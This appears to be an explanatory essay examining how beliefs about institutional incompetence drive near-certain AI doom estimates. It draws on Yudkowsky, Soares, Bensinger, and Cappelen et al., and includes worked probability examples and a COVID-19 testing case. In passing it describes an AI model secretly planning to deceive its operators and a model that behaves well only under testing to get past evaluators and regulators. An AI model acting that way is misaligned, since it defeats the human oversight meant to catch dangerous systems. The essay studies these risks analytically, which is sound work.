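# Civilizational inadequacy as a premise of near-certain AI doom estimates

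## What civilizational inadequacy means and who reasons from it

Civilizational inadequacy is the view that existing institutions predictably leave even well-known, serious problems unsolved. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In a 2017 book he applied it to central banks, hospitals and universities. By 2022 it was part of his case that AI will almost certainly kill everyone.

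Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or permanent loss of human control. People who quote a p(doom) often don't say which of those outcomes they mean or by what date, and either choice can change the number a good deal. The near-certain-doom position is that p(doom) is above 90 percent on the present course.

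A purely technical argument cannot justify that figure, because it can show at most that people will die if someone builds a superintelligence without knowing how to align it. Near-certainty also requires believing that companies will build it anyway, that governments will let them, and that researchers will not find the missing methods first. These are predictions about institutions, and Yudkowsky already had a theory of institutions.

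### Efficient, inexploitable, adequate

The short book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) sets out the theory, mostly with tools from microeconomics. It begins with an old joke about a $20 bill on the pavement. In Scott Alexander's version, from his Slate Star Codex review of the book, *Book Review* (2017), the bill has been on the floor of Grand Central Station for a week. Anyone who sees it should suspect a trick, because any of the thousands of people who walked past could have picked it up. American hospitals are wasteful, even though the same reasoning seems to prove they cannot be, since somebody would have opened a cheaper one and grown rich. The book tries to explain how such waste is possible.

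Yudkowsky's answer depends on distinguishing three properties. A price is *efficient* relative to an observer when that observer cannot predict the average direction of its next move. The prices of large stocks are efficient relative to almost everyone, because a trader who spots an error makes money by correcting it.

A market is *inexploitable* when its prices may be plainly wrong but nobody can profit from knowing it. Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale and 20,000 buyers who think prices only go up, while 10,000 professional investors expect a crash. The investors could short a stock by borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later for less. Nobody can do that with a house, so their pessimism has almost no effect on the price, and the optimists bid against each other until half of them give up.

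*Adequacy* concerns results. For example, part of society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people there have already taken the obvious opportunities to save lives at that rate. Because the definition includes both an input and an expected output, "inadequate" always means inadequate at some task, at some rate. People easily drop that qualifier when they generalize from one hospital or central bank to civilization as a whole.

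### Three causes

One reason an obvious opportunity can go unused is that the people who decide do not benefit from deciding well. Yudkowsky's example is the Bank of Japan, whose governors, he argues, kept money too tight for years at enormous cost to the country. Alexander illustrates the governors' incentives with an invented scorecard. They get ten points if the economy booms under either policy, zero if it collapses under tight money, which is the respectable choice among central bankers, and minus ten if it collapses after they loosen. A governor who sees a 40 percent chance of a boom under tight money will therefore loosen only if doing so raises the chance above 70 percent, even though a smaller increase would also help Japan.

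Another cause is that people who know something cannot convince the people who decide. Economists' standard example is the lemons problem. The owner of a sound used car worth $10,000 cannot prove its condition, so a wary buyer offers $8,000, owners of sound cars withdraw, and the average car on the market gets worse. Yudkowsky thinks public alarm works the same way, because so many people demand attention for so many causes that a listener cannot easily tell who is right.

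The cause he stresses most is the bad equilibrium, in which no one can do better by changing alone, although everyone would gain by changing together. He uses a simplified research world to show that one determined person can overcome one fault in a system, but usually not two at once. Suppose scientists chase citations while funders want to save as many lives as possible per dollar. A scientist willing to give up some citations can then take the best neglected project and get it funded. If funders chase prestige instead, an altruistic scientist can't get funding, and an altruistic funder can't find a scientist to do the work.

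### The infant feeding formula

Yudkowsky's fullest example is an intravenous feeding fluid for newborns who cannot digest food. The standard American product used fat from soybean oil. Many infants on it developed liver disease, and some died. According to the book, doctors had a cheap alternative with better fats, but for years the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not allow its general use. Alexander's later Astral Codex Ten post, *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*, describes a more complicated history.

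In 2002 Kathleen Gura, a pharmacist at Boston Children's Hospital, needed a soy-free fluid for a child with an allergy. She learned of Omegaven, a European product made from fish oil, and the FDA let her import it within 48 hours. A colleague was then testing fluids on laboratory animals to find the cause of the liver disease. Gura gave him her leftover Omegaven, and the animals that received it stayed healthy. The team wrote almost 20 grant proposals, but funders rejected them, saying everyone knew the fats were not to blame.

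In 2004 the hospital gave Omegaven to a newborn who was otherwise going to die, and he recovered. The FDA kept granting permission one patient at a time, and in 2006 it paid for a small randomized trial, in which mortality fell by a factor of four. The trial was too small to persuade other doctors, but its result was too good for the hospital to put more babies in a control group. Fresenius, the manufacturer, did not apply for approval because the disease was rare, the product was cheap and the approval process was expensive. It relented in 2012 after Gura's team campaigned in the press, and the FDA approved the fluid in 2018.

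All the causes are at work here, and the case shows how decent people can produce a terrible result. Fresenius would have paid for an application that mostly benefited the infants. Gura had the knowledge but could not convince funders or journals. Other doctors were waiting for a trial that the Boston team could not in conscience run.

The Omegaven case is weaker as evidence for a general law. Formal proof that the treatment works remained thin, which gives the doubters some excuse, and in Gura's account the FDA was one of her few allies. But Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Drum On The Fish Oil Story* that NBC reported on the unapproved treatment in 2013, so by then knowledge of it had long since spread beyond Boston. The system eventually approved Omegaven, fourteen years after the first baby with liver disease recovered. Alexander estimates that the delay led to hundreds to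 thousands of deaths.

In Yudkowsky's previous favourite example, institutions also acted years late rather than never. Infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in large veins, killed some 60,000 American patients a year, although a five-item checklist could halve the number of infections. When he looked again in 2015, hospitals had begun to adopt such precautions and infections had fallen by 43 percent, so he switched to a problem that was still unsolved. A collection of examples chosen this way will always look bleak, because its author removes cases as institutions solve them.

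### The modesty objection

The main objection to the book is that outsiders should rarely trust their own judgment over that of specialists, because most people who feel sure they know better are wrong, and they feel just as sure as the few who are right. Yudkowsky calls this view modesty and spends the later part of the book attacking it.

He does not claim that outsiders usually win. He defers completely to the market on heavily traded stocks, because so many clever people are paid to be right about them. But the governors of the Bank of Japan earned no bonus for growth, so he sees no reason to presume they were right. He advises looking at the incentives and spending most of one's effort on the question itself, and much less on ranking one's own reliability. He also argues that the case for modesty proves too much, because an atheist who applied it consistently would have to defer to the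 religious majority. If modest people went on to outperform everyone else, he writes, he would start to take notice.

Alexander finds that last test unfair because modesty helps by preventing mistakes, as when his father came home from sales presentations convinced that he needed a time-share and let the family talk him out of it. Alexander warmly recommends the book for its analysis of institutions but calls the attack on modesty its "biggest disappointment". He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thought it was really two separate books. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson admired the account of how smart and well-meaning people produce awful outcomes, but doubted that people need it often. In about two-thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies, he had found a single official who could have solved the problem without any sacrifice and chose not to.

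The Bank of Japan example supports this argument poorly. Yudkowsky based his view on economics bloggers, especially Scott Sumner, and wrote that real output had been trending downward until a new governor began printing money in 2013, after which it grew by 2.3 percent. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the government's figures. Real output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the Great Recession, and Barnett could see no clear change of trend afterwards. Sustained inflation, which the new policy was meant to create, did not appear until 2022 at the earliest. Barnett does not defend the old policy, and Sumner believes that looser money helped, though he finds "trillions of dollars" excessive. Yudkowsky may well have been right about the policy, but he was wrong that events had plainly proved it, and readers who trust his judgment of institutional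 failure should trust it somewhat less as a result.

The book's own claims are fairly restrained. In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky says the main benefit of such analysis is to break a certain kind of "blind trust". He wrote that competence at the Bank of Japan would not have surprised him, and that incompetence would not have surprised him much either. Elsewhere he warns that people who relax their self-criticism even slightly can invent an inadequacy argument for almost anything. These claims fall far short of a 99 percent chance that institutions will fail at a particular task.

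### "Death with Dignity"

Five years later, on April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky abandoned that restraint in a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post opens by calling it obvious that humanity will not solve alignment, "or even try very hard". Kraus (2025) observes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky's pessimism has been stable since then, although the date made the post look like a joke.

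Its central passage is a story in which a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, finds signs that a model may be planning to deceive its operators. Managers ask what they should do, and the researcher knows of no remedy. The managers decide to carry on because the evidence is uncertain, rival projects are close behind, and they can do nothing anyway if the gloomy view is right. Soon the signs disappear. Each manager has a defensible reason, as in the 2017 book, but the harm at stake here is extinction rather than liver disease.

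Yudkowsky writes that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. In this bad equilibrium, restraint by one or two companies changes only who destroys the world. He also does not expect much from a warning shot, a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe that could prompt institutions to act, because he thinks fear does not suddenly make people careful and reasonable.

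He also says that the problem is not mainly social or political. Even people who listened would face a technical task that he considers close to hopeless, because first attempts usually fail and a failure may be final. Since he thinks both the technical and the institutional problems are nearly hopeless, readers cannot tell from the post how much of his pessimism comes from his view of institutions.

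In the post, Yudkowsky measures "dignity" as the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Raising the chance of survival from one in a thousand to two in a thousand adds almost exactly as much dignity as raising it from one in three to one in two. On this scale, someone who thinks survival very unlikely still has a reason to keep working.

### Who holds which estimate

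Yudkowsky is the clearest example of someone who thinks AI doom is nearly certain. According to Kraus, he told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Strictly, this estimate covers only Roose's death, and it has no date.

His 2025 book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, claims that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. Soares has also modelled survival as requiring many separate successes. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) takes the same position as the book, calling extinction the "expected outcome" of building superintelligence with present methods. It gives no percentage and adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert extinction. To turn the conditional claim into a p(doom), one multiplies the chance that somebody builds such a system by the chance that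 it then kills everyone. Because the product cannot be larger than either probability, anyone who reaches 99.5 percent this way must be at least that sure that nobody will stop the builders.

MIRI as an organisation seems less sure of it. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) reported that it had grown more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time and had relatively more hope for agreements between governments to halt frontier AI development. It made communication and policy its top priority, which it would have little reason to do if it were certain of political failure.

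Lower estimates can still be alarming. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has said he would tell governments there is a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he put the "existential threat" at more than 50 percent, without giving a date. MIRI quotes both remarks to support its alarm, though both figures are well below 90 percent. Kraus gives no figure and calls Yudkowsky's confidence premature, since nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in taking power, or what will happen before anyone builds one.

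Kraus challenges the institutional premise directly. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their case with a story in which an AI's makers do no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and nobody suspects AI even after it starts a plague. Kraus finds this implausible because job losses, deepfake scams and autonomous weapons could alarm the public long before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim Kraus thinks would need a book of its own to assess.

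One can also accept the low opinion of institutions and reject the conclusion, because inadequate institutions are fatal only if alignment is hard enough to require adequate ones. *Success without dignity* predicts no great display of competence but argues that "luck could be enough", since alignment may prove easier than the pessimists believe. On that view, every institutional improvement raises the odds, even a modest one.

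### Will, skill and time

"Institutions will fail" can mean at least three things, and Yudkowsky's writing moves between them with little notice. It can mean that the people in charge lack the will, so they could take a precaution but prefer not to. The words "or even try very hard" express this complaint, and the Bank of Japan scorecard is a model of it. It can also mean that they lack the skill. The managers in the DeepMind story might have stopped the project if anyone had been able to offer them a remedy, but goodwill would not have produced one.

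Third, they may lack the time. Gura's hospital had both the will and the skill by 2004, but approval of the nutrient fluid still took until 2018. The deadline for AI may be close. MIRI's researchers have written that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Institutions that take fourteen years to act would be too late across most of that range, even if they eventually got everything right.

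These claims call for different evidence. A company that skips a cheap precaution it knows about lacks the will. A well-funded team that tries hard and fails lacks the skill, and its failure is little evidence of how governments or managers behave. A sound law that comes into force after the harm suggests a lack of time. The remedies also differ. Money and talent can add to skill, but they do little for a company whose incentives discourage precautions. The long halt that MIRI hopes for would give researchers time to try to acquire the skill, but governments would need the will to impose it.

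## How the premise turns many separate problems into one high probability

Turning a low opinion of institutions into a p(doom) requires deciding how many problems humanity faces, whether it must solve all of them or only one, and whether a civilization that solves one is likely to solve the rest. Two people who agree about how badly institutions perform can reach very different estimates because they answer these questions differently.

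In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), put the chance of ruin "in our lifetimes" above 90 percent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. His figure covers only misaligned AI, not deliberate misuse, because he thinks people who had overcome every other obstacle would probably be reasonable enough to handle misuse.

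Soares wrote the post because people kept misreading him. They thought he was predicting an unlikely catastrophe, and they could not see how he was so sure. He thinks survival is the unlikely outcome. His argument is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures is enough to cause ruin. Ruin follows if the world is in no state to use AI well, if researchers do not solve alignment, or if the developer bungles the last steps. Every further requirement for survival adds another way to fail.

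### What has to go right

The first group of requirements concerns the state of the world. There must be a way to prevent the world's destruction using an early AGI no more capable than people could realistically align. A leading organisation must know of this strategy and accept it. The organisation also needs time to work out how to build an AGI it can align, and then to build, align and use it. Soares thinks this very likely requires either that nobody else can build AGI for several years or that every organisation able to do so is cautious and avoids pressuring the others. Finally, governments must not blunder in ways that stop a group from saving the world.

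On the technical side, some people must see themselves as working on alignment, and their work must be central to how developers build and deploy AGI. They must work productively and notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. They must also be able to build on each other's results, unless the problems need few steps in sequence or the teams have a great deal of time. And they must do much of the work without an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off deploying a misaligned one until they finish.

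The remaining requirements apply inside the developer. The first teams with access to AGI must care about alignment in the right way, which for Soares rules out people who think raising the system with kindness is enough. The bureaucracy must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, probably under immense pressure and while its experts disagree. Staff must spot warning signs, and may need a lot of standing in the organisation to get anyone to act on them. The team must not leak the technology or split up in a way that spreads it. It also must not leak its insights beforehand, because a developer with a three-year lead has far more room to work on alignment than one with six months.

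That makes fifteen requirements, and Soares says the lists are incomplete. Only two depend mainly on facts outside anyone's control, namely whether a workable strategy exists and whether researchers can divide up the work on alignment. The others depend largely on how people and organisations behave. He gives no probabilities, but a list this long is persuasive without them. If each requirement had an 85 percent chance of being met, given success on all the earlier ones, humanity's chance of survival would be only about 9 percent.

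Soares calls this a toy model and admits that some requirements can stand in for others. A good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team or poor coordination between countries. Humanity might also avoid the problem, for example by learning to copy human brains into software before anyone builds AGI. Each of these alternatives adds another way to survive, which makes survival more likely.

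A commenter called titotal found another missing "or". Soares assumes, without stating it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If early systems might lose, people could survive without meeting any of the fifteen requirements. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who had helped edit the post, replied that human scientific ability is an accidental by-product of evolution and should be easy to surpass. He noted that in the board game Go, a professional last beat the best AI only a year after an AI first beat a professional.

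### Multiplying stages

Yudkowsky had criticised similar arithmetic years earlier. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each. Six 50 percent chances multiply to 1.6 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him about a 75 percent chance of passing the last two, compared with the 25 percent implied by Silver's figures.

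In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky traces the mistake to three habits. First, people forget that each probability must assume success at every earlier stage. If Trump had already succeeded at four stages, he would be a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August, and it is hard to adjust enough for a surprise one has only imagined. Second, people overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into more stages. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a short reference entry, adds that people who have read about overconfidence are most at risk, since they will hesitate to write down 90 percent even when it is right.

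Multiplying the stages is valid if the probabilities are conditional and the stages are necessary. Jeff Kaufman made roughly this defence after Yudkowsky called Kaufman's estimates for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, an egregious case. He said that his figures were already conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because they seemed much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy.

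Soares raises an objection to his own post. He had warned others against making an event look unlikely by multiplying stages, and now he seemed to be doing the same to survival. His colleague Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, later illustrated the problem with a person who splits the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each, because 99 percent sounds sensible. Together, those estimates imply a 63 percent chance that everyone dies. Harms was criticising an optimist's use of stages, but his example applies equally to a long list of requirements for survival.

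Soares concedes that his items are correlated, mainly because "the world is derpy", meaning generally incompetent. His main evidence is the American response to COVID-19. A civilization able to solve one of these problems could probably solve others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the chances of solving each problem. He adds that listing more problems cannot push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence.

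He then names the one variable that could overturn his whole argument, which is whether humanity will rapidly become much more competent about AGI "than it appears to be about everything else". He doubts it will, because he thinks shocks tend to make the world stranger, and seldom saner. His remaining hope comes from the chance that he has misjudged humanity's competence, the chance that his whole model is wrong, and a tiny chance that humanity gets past every obstacle anyway.

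Civilizational inadequacy enters the probability as a belief about *shared competence*, an underlying quality of institutions that makes success or failure on different problems go together. This belief answers the charge that the probabilities were multiplied carelessly. But if competence ties the outcomes together, the fifteen requirements are much less like fifteen separate reasons for pessimism, and the estimate depends mostly on a single judgment about institutions.

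### Three problems, one cause

Suppose, using invented numbers, that solving each of three problems depends on whether institutions are competent when needed, and that there is a 10 percent chance they will be. Competent institutions solve each problem with probability 0.9, and incompetent ones with probability 0.2. The overall chance of solving any one problem is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 27 percent.

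In an *all-must-succeed structure*, humanity survives only if it solves every problem. In an *any-one-suffices structure*, it survives if at least one of several safeguards works. The table gives the chance of survival in each structure, first for three unrelated problems, each with a 27 percent chance of success, and then for problems whose outcomes depend on the same underlying competence.

| Survival requires | Unrelated problems | Shared competence |
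|---|---|---|
| Solving all three | 2% | 8% |
| Solving at least one | 61% | 54% |

If humanity must solve three problems to survive, and success on each depends partly on how competent its institutions are, survival is about four times as likely as it would be if the problems were independent. Suppose the first problem has a 27 percent chance of being solved. Someone who sees institutions solve it should raise the chance that they are competent from 10 percent to 33 percent, which makes success on the second problem 43 percent likely. After a second success, the third is 68 percent likely. Multiplying 27, 43 and 68 percent gives an 8 percent chance of survival. Using 27 percent all three times would repeat Silver's mistake and give only 2 percent.

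When one solution is enough, humanity is in danger only if all three attempts fail. Because the attempts depend on the same institutional competence, each failure also makes the next more likely. The chance of failure is 73 percent on the first problem, 79 percent after one failure, and 80 percent after two. These increases are small because the example already assumes that institutions are probably incompetent, so each failure adds little evidence of incompetence.

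Correlation makes it more likely that institutions solve all of the problems, and also more likely that they solve none. It therefore improves the odds of a good outcome when every problem must be solved, and worsens them when solving any one would be enough.

The example also mostly supports Soares's claim about a floor. If ten problems must all be solved instead of three, treating them as unrelated gives survival odds of about two in a million. Assuming that they all depend on the same institutional competence gives 3.5 percent, nearly all of it from the worlds where institutions are competent. That is still below the 10 percent chance of competence, because even competent institutions fail at each problem one time in ten. Soares's floor would hold exactly only if competent institutions solved every problem.

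### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive AI. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. In the alignment story, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy us. In the oversight story, some of these systems have goals that do give them a reason to destroy us, but people reliably detect those systems and shut them off.

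Humanity is doomed only if all four stories fail. The paper defines doom as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's power to make meaningful choices, within the next few thousand years. This definition is narrower than the usual one for p(doom) because it excludes a world in which AI holds political control but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom.

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance of doom by multiplying the chances that each story fails. If each story has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of doom is 66 percent. It falls to 6 percent if each has a 50 percent chance, and to 0.01 percent if each has a 90 percent chance. A reader who trusts alignment most, and gives the four stories 10, 20, 50 and 40 percent in the order above, gets 22 percent. A reader who has more faith in a ban, and gives them 5, 30, 20 and 10 percent, gets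 48 percent.

These results are correct, but the paper has two errors elsewhere. It states that chances of 5 to 25 percent per story imply a probability of doom between roughly 24 and 81 percent, but the lower figure should be 32. It also states that its strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times more likely than its pessimist does. That ratio applies to destruction, which the pessimist considers 6,561 times more likely than the optimist does. Their survival estimates, 99.99 percent and 34 percent, differ by a factor of about three.

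Reaching a 90 percent chance of doom in this model requires giving each story less than a 3 percent chance of working, given that the earlier ones have failed. With Soares's fifteen requirements, an 85 percent chance of success at every step gives the same result. Most of the gap between the two estimates therefore comes from the choice of structure rather than from judgments about how competent governments are.

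The paper makes the probability of each of the four stories conditional on the failure of the ones before, so it does not assume that they are independent. But readers have to supply those conditional numbers themselves, so they can still commit the multiple-stage fallacy. A world that has tried and failed to ban dangerous AI, and has then failed to align it, probably does not have excellent oversight. The paper's closing estimate, that doom is at least 5 percent likely, is modest enough to hold despite considerable error in these numbers, but a very low estimate is more sensitive to such error.

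Reversing one number in the worked example shows why. If institutions are 90 percent likely to be competent and any one solution is enough, treating the problems as unrelated gives a 0.5 percent chance of doom, while assuming they all depend on the same competence gives 5 percent. An optimist who saw institutions fail on the first problem would be very surprised and should become much less hopeful about the rest.

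Harms's dispute with the blogger Bentham's Bulldog is of this kind. Bentham's Bulldog had named five ways humanity might avoid doom from misaligned AI and given them chances of 10, 70, 70, 60 and 20 percent, which leaves a 2.6 percent chance of catastrophe. The blogger said these figures were already conditional. Harms answered that saying so does not guarantee they were adjusted enough. He also thought the list missed other routes to disaster, such as a single rogue system among many aligned ones, or people gradually losing influence as they compete to keep up with machines. Bentham's Bulldog did count misuse separately, at 8 percent, so the blogger's estimate of total risk was several times the 2.6 percent figure.

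One survival story can also make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Since nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one has obvious benefits and may barely change the chance of a ban. But in this case, adding up the strength of each safeguard separately would give the wrong answer.

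### Safeguards that fail together

In engineering, defence in depth means stacking several protections in case one fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this depends on the protections having different weaknesses. If ten layers each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail at once in one case out of ten billion. If the same conditions defeat all ten, they fail together 10 percent of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

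Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability, a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour, or a developer unwilling to make sacrifices for safety. They found that training on people's ratings of a model's answers, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one share almost all their weaknesses. These three techniques require little sacrifice from developers. The techniques with the fewest of these weaknesses require much more. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals, and that would probably be far less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

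Dung and Mai base the comparison on their own reasoning about a sample of techniques, and they call it exploratory. Still, it suggests how an institutional failure can produce a technical one. Researchers may invent several protections with different weaknesses, but a company afraid of falling behind will use the cheap ones, which fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai expect private developers to resist using the expensive techniques and think publicly funded projects might be better placed to pursue them.

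Their study leaves out governance, but the same logic applies there. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, may on paper have four layers of protection: a safety framework, which is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which precautions; outside evaluators who test its models; a regulator that supervises it; and a treaty that binds its government.

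In practice, the institutions meant to prevent a disaster may fail together because they share incentives. An evaluator who needs a developer's permission to see a model has a reason not to offend the developer, and a regulator whose government wants its own companies to win the AI race has a reason not to slow them down. The institutions may also share information, and if they all rely on the developer's test results, a model that behaves well only during tests will get past all of them. A jump in capability over a few months could also leave evaluators, legislators and treaty negotiators all without enough time to act.

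Suppose each of the four layers fails to stop a dangerous release half the time. If they fail independently, the release gets through about 6 percent of the time. Now suppose that in 40 percent of cases the developer's tests miss the danger and every layer fails for that reason, while in the other cases each layer independently fails one time in six. The release now gets through about 40 percent of the time, but auditing the layers one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each still fails half the time overall.

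Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that if essential institutions come to depend on the same AI models, infrastructure or decision pipelines, their failures can become correlated too. They also note that the institutions responsible for preventing a catastrophe may be the ones needed for recovery. For reasons like these, they reject using a single multiplication of probabilities to cover every route to disaster, and they don't estimate the probability of extinction.

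A new safeguard is therefore most useful when it has its own sources of money and information. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a less reliable technique over a more reliable one that shares the weaknesses of existing techniques. Similarly, a mediocre regulator that runs its own tests may add more protection than an excellent one that relies on the developer's reports.

### Which structure fits AI

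MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, which Bensinger wrote in 2023, quotes a listener who explained why Yudkowsky and an interviewer had talked past each other for four hours. The interviewer pictured the end of humanity as a chain of events, so preventing any one of them would save everyone. Yudkowsky thought human survival was the chain, so any one failure would break it. Bensinger agrees with Yudkowsky and lists ten difficulties, including short timelines, the opacity of current systems and a world that was not taking the danger seriously. He says that each looks solvable alone but that together they are dire.

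Bensinger structured the argument differently, however, when the philosopher David Chalmers asked for it as premises and a conclusion. This version concerns AI that can reason about all the hard sciences about as well as people do. Bensinger argues that without breakthroughs in alignment, such systems will not value human survival for its own sake, and that systems that don't value it will want to kill everyone if they understand their situation and have the means. He also argues that unless there is a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination, developers will make early systems capable enough to do it. His "Inadequacy" premise is that very likely neither kind of breakthrough will come before the first such AI. He concludes that humanity will very likely destroy itself within five years of that AI's invention.

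The inadequacy premise is that neither of two breakthroughs will happen, so either one would make it false. If each had an independent 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 19 percent, which is too high for near-certain doom. If they could only happen together, the chance of either would drop to 10 percent. Shared incompetence therefore strengthens Bensinger's argument, but it is the main reason to think survival is more likely than it looks from Soares's list. Pessimists who appeal to a generally incompetent world need to say which argument's structure they are assuming.

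Bensinger notes that even a breakthrough might not be enough, so the chance of survival could be lower than these figures. He also says the argument rests mostly on how hard and unfamiliar the problems are, and less on strong claims about society. He and his colleagues expect governments to respond badly, possibly mainly because they expect AI to improve very fast. In MIRI's list of ten difficulties, he writes that he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AGI was 200 years away. On this account, the common cause of failure is more a shortage of time than a lack of will or skill.

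AI is partly a chain and partly a set of backups. Soares's list contains several alternatives. The four survival stories contain chains, since a ban would need the agreement of every country able to build dangerous AI, and oversight would have to work on every dangerous system for thousands of years. Cappelen and colleagues argue that even small risks would add up over such a period. They cite nuclear accidents and the Hindenburg disaster as shocks that held a technology back, but concede that none of their examples has shaped a technology for anything like a thousand years.

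A halt by governments is the hardest part to classify. On Soares's 2022 list, it is only a way to give researchers more time, and survival still depends on someone eventually using an aligned AGI well. MIRI now hopes mainly for such a halt, but as Harms describes it, the aim is still to let alignment research catch up. A halt can therefore make up for a lack of careful developers for a while, but it removes the need for alignment only if it lasts indefinitely.

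The worked example can illustrate this if its three problems are finding alignment methods, getting developers to apply them carefully, and getting governments to halt development, with shared competence and the same probabilities as before. If either a lasting halt or good methods carefully applied would be enough on its own, humanity survives 31 percent of the time. If survival requires good methods plus either careful developers or a halt, the figure falls to 15 percent. Treating the problems as unrelated would change either figure by less than three percentage points.

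The 15 percent version is closer to what MIRI now hopes for, though it is somewhat too gloomy, because a long halt should also improve the odds of finding the methods. It puts the chance of doom at 85 percent, which is dreadful but not near-certain. To pass 90 percent with everything else unchanged, a pessimist would have to put the chance of competent institutions at about 3 percent instead of 10. Halving the success rate of incompetent institutions would raise the chance of doom only to 89 percent.

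## The response to COVID-19

Soares's main evidence that the world is generally incompetent is its response to the pandemic. He writes that the US government banned private COVID-19 testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use such equipment. He also regards the pandemic as a warning shot that the world mishandled, so he expects little good to come of a warning shot from AI.

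The testing charge is close to the truth. From February 4, 2020, a laboratory needed emergency authorization from the FDA to use its own test on patients, and for most of that month the only authorized test came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). This was legally a licensing rule, and anyone could apply, but in practice it kept private and hospital laboratories out of testing for 25 days, until the FDA relaxed it on February 29.

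The evidence for confiscation is weaker. Charlie Baker, then governor of Massachusetts, said federal authorities at the Port of New York had taken three million masks that his state had ordered. The Federal Emergency Management Agency denied seizing supplies from states. The federal government did have legal power to put its own orders ahead of other buyers', and states often bid against it. Soares presents confiscation as settled policy, but it was an allegation by governors that the agency disputed.

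He is right about masks, but he leaves out why officials discouraged buying them. On February 29 the US surgeon general told the public on Twitter to "STOP BUYING MASKS!" because hospitals were running short. Saving masks for nurses was sensible, but the same message said masks would not protect ordinary people, a claim for which officials had little evidence. On April 3 the CDC began recommending cloth face coverings.

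### How the United States lost February

Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on about January 12. The CDC gave the job of designing a test to a research laboratory that studied respiratory viruses other than influenza. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the US health department's inspector general, reports that this laboratory had two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000. It had never been set up to manufacture test kits and had no written procedures for doing so, whereas the CDC's influenza laboratory made a new test every year.

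On January 15 the lead scientist told managers that the work would need about 20 more people, mainly from the influenza division. About 13 came, some part-time. Colleagues remembered the lead scientist calling other parts of the agency to plead for help while those units tried to keep their own teams together.

The laboratory also had no samples of the virus, so it needed synthetic viral material to check that the test worked. Outside manufacturers said they could not start making it for at least two weeks. A second CDC laboratory was already making the chemicals for the kits. It normally avoided making viral material in the same space, because a trace of it in the chemicals could make a clean sample look infected. Under pressure to hurry, the second laboratory agreed to make both, with separate machines in separate rooms. The CDC then sent out kits before it had finished its quality checks.

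Within days, some state and local public health laboratories reported that they could not get the kits to work. The CDC's own investigation eventually found a design flaw and contamination of one component, according to Medical Xpress' *CDC internal investigation probes first batch of COVID-19 tests* (2021). The CDC attributed the contamination to the research laboratory, although BuzzFeed News' *The CDC Blames Contamination And Design Flaws* cites emails suggesting that the manufacturing laboratory was responsible. The CDC began shipping new kits on February 28, according to MedTech Dive's report on a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. Other developers' tests began to arrive the next day.

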